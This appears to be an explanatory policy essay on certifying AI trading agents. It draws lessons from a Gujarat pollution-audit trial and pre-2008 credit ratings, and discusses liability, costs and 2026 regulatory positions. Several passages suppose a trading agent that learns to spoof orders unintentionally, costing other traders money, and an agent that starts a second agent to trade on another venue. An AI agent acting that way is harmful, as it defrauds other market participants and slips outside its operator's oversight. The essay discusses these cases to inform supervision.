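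Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| Pollution readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference, or false reports of compliance | 29% | 5% |

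Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors reported readings just below the limit for 73% of plants, where a reading would pass without looking suspiciously low.

Under the old system, 44% of readings were really above the limit, and these numbers suggest that auditors passed roughly two-thirds of those. Under the new system, they passed about one in seven of the readings that were above the limit. The reforms therefore cut the false pass rate from above the 46% limit in the earlier inspection example to well below it.

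Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system. So the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punished hardest. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The estimated reduction in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

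The trial introduced the first three changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise the bonus separately.

### What would carry over to trading

A back-checker in Gujarat could repeat a measurement in the same chimney with the same instrument. A second certifier could recheck the broker's gate and kill switch at least as reliably, because smoke varies from day to day, whereas a hash would confirm that the software hadn't changed.

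Rechecking the agent's conduct is harder. Suppose the first certifier reports no spoofing in 250 simulated days, and a second certifier runs 250 new days. If the second finds spoofing on 20 days, the first report is hardly believable. If it finds spoofing on only one, the first certifier may have been honest, since an agent that spoofs on average one day in 250 has a 37% chance of completing such a test without spoofing. Two honest reviewers could also disagree about whether a sequence of orders was spoofing. An accuracy bonus would therefore work best for controls and frequent faults, and would partly reward luck when faults are rare.

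Random assignment also means the broker might get a certifier that works for its rivals. The Gujarat plants hardly faced this problem, because Duflo and colleagues had 42 audit firms in the first year and a competitor could learn little of use from a plant's smoke. Far fewer firms could test a trading agent. The supervisor could let the broker reject one or two names and then draw at random from the rest, which would protect the broker's strategy while leaving it little room to shop for a lenient certifier.

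Back-checks also need penalties. Suppose a certifier can earn an extra $10,000 by passing an unsafe agent, and has a one in five chance of a back-check that exposes it. The penalty must then exceed $50,000 for cheating to lose money on average. Gujarat's regulator already punished plants, and had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of those in the sample in the year before the trial. If a financial supervisor did not read the certificates it received, more honest reports might not change how firms behaved.

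The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that its results may not apply to other sectors. It still supports a system in which private auditors run the tests, a central fund pays them, and the supervisor assigns them and repeats a fifth of the tests. The same ten reviewers could then oversee about 450 tests a year, enough for about 112 agents instead of 22.

### Credit ratings before 2008

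Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the company issuing a bond usually chose and paid the agency that rated it. Agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities backed by American mortgages, and those securities lost much of their value when house prices fell.

The losses alone don't prove that the payments biased the ratings, because the agencies also misjudged the housing market. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that offer stronger evidence. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of other debts. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the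 same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Credit ratings and trading-agent certificates both forecast rare failures, so a lenient rating agency or certifier can look competent for years. Failures can also happen together, as they did when house prices fell across the United States, and as they would if twenty certified agents sold at the same moment. But a certifier can test an agent on thousands of simulated days, which a rating agency can't do with the housing market. These simulations give a supervisor a way to catch lenient certifiers before a crisis.

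In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general that issuers would pay for ratings upfront. If the broker paid its certifier in advance, it couldn't withhold the fee after a bad result, but it could still hire someone else the next year. Having someone other than the broker choose the certifier also removes the pressure to please the broker in order to be rehired.

### Who answers for a wrong certificate

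Suppose the broker's certified agent spoofs in February and costs other traders $2 million. If the certifier reported 250 simulated days but ran only 100, it made a false statement and should lose its right to certify. If it ran all 250 days properly, it may have done nothing wrong, because a clean result only shows that the agent probably fails on no more than 1.2% of days. If the AI company changed the language model without the promised ten days' notice, it broke its agreement with the broker.

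In Europe, the broker would still be responsible to the supervisor, even for algorithms it buys. If its contracts allowed, it might recover money from the AI company or the certifier in a separate dispute.

The AFM likewise insists that firms stay fully accountable when they use self-learning models. It suggests that every agent able to submit, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. An agent created by another agent would inherit its parent's regulatory status, so if a broker's agent started a second one to trade on another venue, the broker would answer for both.

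If one firm is responsible, the supervisor can act without first working through several companies' contracts. But that firm may not control everything it answers for. The AFM points out that a firm may be unable to reconstruct its trades if a supplier doesn't provide adequate logs, version control or access to source data. A large bank might get these by threatening to take its business elsewhere, but a mid-sized broker has less leverage. The certifier could help by refusing a certificate until the broker's contract requires the AI company to provide them.

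### Whether a certificate should protect the firm

Firms have little reason to seek a voluntary certificate unless they get something for it. A supervisor could inspect certified firms less often, or the law could let them use the certificate as a defence when an agent does harm. Either reward would make the cost of a mistake more predictable, which might encourage a careful firm to launch a useful agent it would otherwise have held back.

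A firm may take less care once it has this protection. Suppose proper monitoring of its agent would cost the broker $100,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $5 million loss to other traders from 4% to 1%. Monitoring would then prevent $150,000 of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs, but whether the broker does it depends on the legal rule.

| What the certified broker pays | Expected payment without monitoring | Expected payment with monitoring | Is monitoring worth $100,000 to the broker? |
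|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm | $200,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Half the harm | $100,000 | $25,000 | No |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | No |
| Nothing if it monitored properly, otherwise all the harm | $200,000 | $0 | Yes |

Even a half discount is enough to make the broker stop monitoring. A defence that depends on continued care avoids this, but it leaves other traders with $50,000 a year in expected losses. A court would also have to tell proper monitoring from a pretence, and records could show that staff opened every alert by the next day but not how carefully they considered it.

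These figures assume that, without a certificate, the broker would pay for all the harm. But many traders misled by a spoofed order never find out, so firms already pay too little, and any discount would make them pay even less.

Lighter supervision is a safer reward for certification than a legal defence because a supervisor can reverse it. If the broker's gate suddenly rejects ten times as many orders as usual, the supervisor can resume inspections the next day. A legal defence would still protect the firm for trades it had already made. Lighter supervision could still create false reassurance, so it should depend on the firm's record as well as its certificate. A supervisor could also treat the certificate as evidence of care when setting a fine, without promising a reduction in advance.

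In *Building A Regulatory Framework for AI in Financial Markets*, a speech she gave as a CFTC commissioner, Johnson (2024) called for heavier penalties for people who intentionally use AI for fraud or manipulation, as a deterrent. The proposal would cover a trader who built an agent to spoof, but not a broker whose agent learned to spoof without anyone intending it. Johnson also warned that AI makes intent harder to prove, which would limit how often the heavier penalties applied.

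### What certification would cost small firms

No one appears to have published figures on what it costs to certify a trading agent. Much of the cost probably doesn't depend on how much the agent trades, because a small firm's agent needs about as many simulated trading days as a large firm's. If four tests a year cost $200,000, a firm that earns $2 million a year from market making would spend 10% of that revenue on them, while a firm that earns $200 million would spend 0.1%.

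An expensive certificate might lead some small firms to stop making markets, and their customers would get worse prices. The remaining firms' agents could also collude more easily, as Dou and colleagues' simulations suggest. The AFM already worries that the computing power and data needed for AI trading are concentrated in a few large firms, and the expense of certification could make this worse.

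A central fund would help if firms paid into it in proportion to their trading. Large firms might object to subsidising their rivals, but their agents do more damage when they fail.

Small firms could also share a certified gate. This is less risky than sharing a certified language model, because a gate doesn't choose trades and so wouldn't make the firms trade alike. A fault in the gate would still affect every firm at once.

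Exempting small agents is another option, provided the limit applies to the firm's total exposure. Otherwise a firm could split one large agent into ten small ones. But small firms aren't always safer, as shown by the German firms that didn't understand the algorithms they had bought. Reducing what small firms pay for the test makes more sense than making it easier to pass.

### Where regulators and industry stood in 2026

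The AFM has suggested, for debate, that supervisors set more predictable and proportionate expectations for firms with well-governed AI and scrutinise opaque or high-risk systems more closely. It argues that this would reward firms for making their systems trustworthy. It doesn't propose a certificate or a legal defence.

The hard part is deciding which systems are well governed. The AFM suggests that firms keep, at a minimum, records of a model's versions, retraining, changes to its objective and human interventions. It also wants firms to show that their safeguards still work after retraining, and tells regulators not to rely on built-in safeguards alone. An independent certifier could check much of this, but a firm might keep perfect records of an agent that behaves badly.

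According to A-Team Insight, the FIX Trading Community advised Singapore's financial regulator to base new guidelines on standards that firms already follow, such as RTS 6 and DORA, the EU's law on financial firms' digital resilience. It also wants a common international definition of AI, so that firms can't exploit differences between countries' rules. Each time a model is fine-tuned or its data is refreshed, it wants a test of whether the change is material. Using existing standards would save firms from learning a second system, and would also favour FIX's own format for certifying algorithms.

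FIX would make company boards directly accountable for how well AI governance works. A board can pay for better tests or cancel a launch, which a compliance officer often can't. But its members may understand the agent even less than the compliance staff do. Board accountability would be more useful if the board received an independent test report along with the firm's own.

Under a stricter version of this approach, existing duties are enough. Firms must already test their algorithms, control their orders and answer for the results, whatever technology they use, so a certificate might only add paperwork. The Citigroup crash and ESMA's review of pre-trade controls show that firms didn't always meet their duties, which is a reason for more checking but also a reason to doubt that another duty would help. The results from Gujarat suggest a way to settle this, since the pollution limits there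 stayed the same and only the checking changed.

In the United States, the debate is still mostly about whom the existing rules cover. In June, House Democrats asked the SEC when an agent or its developer must register. The question matters most for retail customers, because a developer that had to register would have duties of its own, and less of the responsibility would fall on the customer.

The CFTC's forum on 28 October was the first in a series of public roundtables. The CFTC (2026) said it wanted to promote responsible innovation while protecting market participants and market integrity. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said the agency had to engage directly with the people building, using and studying the technology. According to Law360, he promised a "grounded" approach that would also take account of the risks of agentic finance.

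Selig went a little further in WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*, where he indicated that the CFTC may write new rules as AI moves into riskier uses such as trading and financial advice. He doesn't want to stifle innovation, but thinks algorithms that trade or give advice will need guardrails. He also expects many new tools that let people develop trading strategies by chatting with an AI. Many of those people will have no compliance department, so a rule that relies on the user to certify the agent would protect them poorly.
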